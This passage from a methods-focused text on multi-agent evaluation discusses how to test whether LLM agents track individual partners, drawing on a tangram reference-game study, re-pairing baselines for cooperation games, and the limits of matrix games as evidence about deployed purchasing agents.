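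A second partner would make the switch much more informative. Suppose Ana and Ben take strict turns with the agent, and both cooperate until Ana starts to defect. A direct reciprocator becomes less cooperative toward Ana and treats Ben as before. If the agent decides before its partner moves, a copier cooperates with Ana, because the latest partner move was Ben's cooperation, and defects against Ben, because the latest partner move was Ana's defection.

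### Pairing speakers who never met

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses language to test whether behaviour depends on a particular partner. It compares people and agents in a game where one player describes an abstract shape, called a tangram, and the other has to find it among 20. Human pairs tend to start with long descriptions and settle on short labels such as "the batman". Psychologists call such a label a conceptual pact because it is an agreement between two particular partners, based on what they have said to each other.

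Two speakers may also use the same words simply because they are describing the same shape. To account for this, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another that described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience with the shape but had never talked to each other. The researchers then measured how often a turn contained an expression that both members of the pair used.

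For people, the odds of a shared expression were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones (95% confidence interval 6.51 to 7.20). For agents, all copies of GPT-5, the ratio was 1.26 (0.99 to 1.61). The agents' interval includes 1, so the data don't clearly show that an agent's wording depended on its partner.

However, this measure could have missed a partner effect in the agents. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and about 98% of those turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs. Doubling the odds of a shared expression would raise that rate only to 99%. The agents also had fewer chances to form pacts, because a session ended as soon as an agent revealed the target shape's label. Agent pairs described each shape 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

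Measures that do not depend on shared words support the same conclusion. People needed an average of 3.93 turns per successful round over the first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while agents stayed at 2.03. Agents also barely shortened their descriptions. However, they had no reason to save words, and Wang and colleagues describe their artificial pairs as a diagnostic check, not a causal test.

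### Re-pairing players in a cooperation game

The same method could provide a baseline for cooperation games. The analyst calculates how often an agent's move matches its partner's previous move, then repeats the calculation using the move that a partner in another game made in the same round. A higher match rate in the real pairs suggests that the players' moves depend on their shared history.

Suppose an agent and its partner each cooperate in 90% of rounds, independently of each other. The agent's move matches the partner's previous one 82% of the time, because both are cooperation in 81% of cases and both are defection in 1%. Re-pairing the players also gives 82%, so the high match rate is not evidence of reciprocity. If the agent instead plays tit-for-tat against the same partner, the match rate is 100% with the actual partner and still 82% after re-pairing. Matching the round number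 when re-pairing also helps if agents tend to defect near a known end, since both players can defect in the last round without responding to each other.

Re-pairing doesn't show which player is following the other, so an agent that just repeats itself can seem to reciprocate against a tit-for-tat partner. It also can't distinguish a copier from a reciprocator when each record has only one partner, because both have the same excess.

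An interleaved record solves the second problem because the analyst can re-pair moves within it. Using only rounds in which Cleo moved last, the analyst compares the agent's treatment of Ana with Ana's last move and then with Ben's. If each partner moves by coin toss, a copier matches each of these two moves half the time, while a direct reciprocator playing tit-for-tat matches Ana's every time and Ben's half the time.

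Experimenters can also re-pair players during the game by exchanging only Ana's lines between two games' records and seeing whether the agent's treatment of her changes. Exchanging two copies of the same model would change nothing, because a copy that receives the other game's record has everything the other agent had. Exchanging Ana's lines is a causal test, unlike re-pairing data after the fact. The latter is most useful for existing data from games in which nobody randomized the moves.

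The finding about wording may not carry over to reciprocity. In the tangram game, a model can describe a shape well from general knowledge and the picture in front of it, without using anything its partner said earlier. To treat Ana and Ben differently, an agent has to use the record of what each did, such as whether Ana defected in round 3. This gives it a reason to track its partners, which is largely missing in the tangram game.

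The opposite result wouldn't carry over either. If agents did adopt their partners' labels, they might be repeating words already in the text without tracking who introduced them, much as an agent can copy recent moves without tracking who made them.

### Matrix games and deployed agents

All the cooperation experiments in this section use matrix games, in which a few actions and their payoffs fit in a small table. These games may be weak evidence about how deployed agents behave. A purchasing agent, for example, reads emails, compares offers and negotiates prices, but it isn't told the payoff of paying a supplier early. It also may not know whether a late delivery was the supplier's fault or the result of a storm.

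Language models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues labelled the actions A0 and A1 to keep models from recognising the game, and the network study used GREEN and BROWN. Such labels don't always prevent recognition. In an example from *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash identified the game from its payoffs as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". An agent that recognises the game may play tit-for-tat because textbooks recommend it, and then behave quite differently toward a supplier.

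A controlled game can isolate an agent's ability to connect a past act with the right partner, which a purchasing agent also needs. In real correspondence, if the agent pays supplier B late, the cause could be B's prices, a cash shortage or supplier A's late delivery. In a game with random moves, the experimenter can change only what A did. If the agent confuses two partners in a record of eight short lines, there is reason to worry that it will also confuse suppliers across hundreds of emails.

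This reply is more convincing about an agent's ability to reciprocate than about its willingness. An agent may know what Ana did but ignore it because it treats the game as a calculation, as Qwen3-8B seems to have done. The same agent may still hold a late delivery against a supplier. Success in the game is also limited evidence, because an agent that can keep three partners apart in a tidy list may lose track of them when the same facts are scattered across long messages.

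Experimenters can test how far the results carry over by keeping the schedule and changing the setting. In a supplier version, for example, coin tosses decide whether each supplier delivers on time, the suppliers' messages arrive in random order, and the agent then decides whether to pay one of them early. The conflict trials, crosstalk rate and recall probes work as before. If an agent responds to the right partner in the matrix game but not in the supplier version, the experimenter can add the realistic features one at a time to find out which causes the failure.
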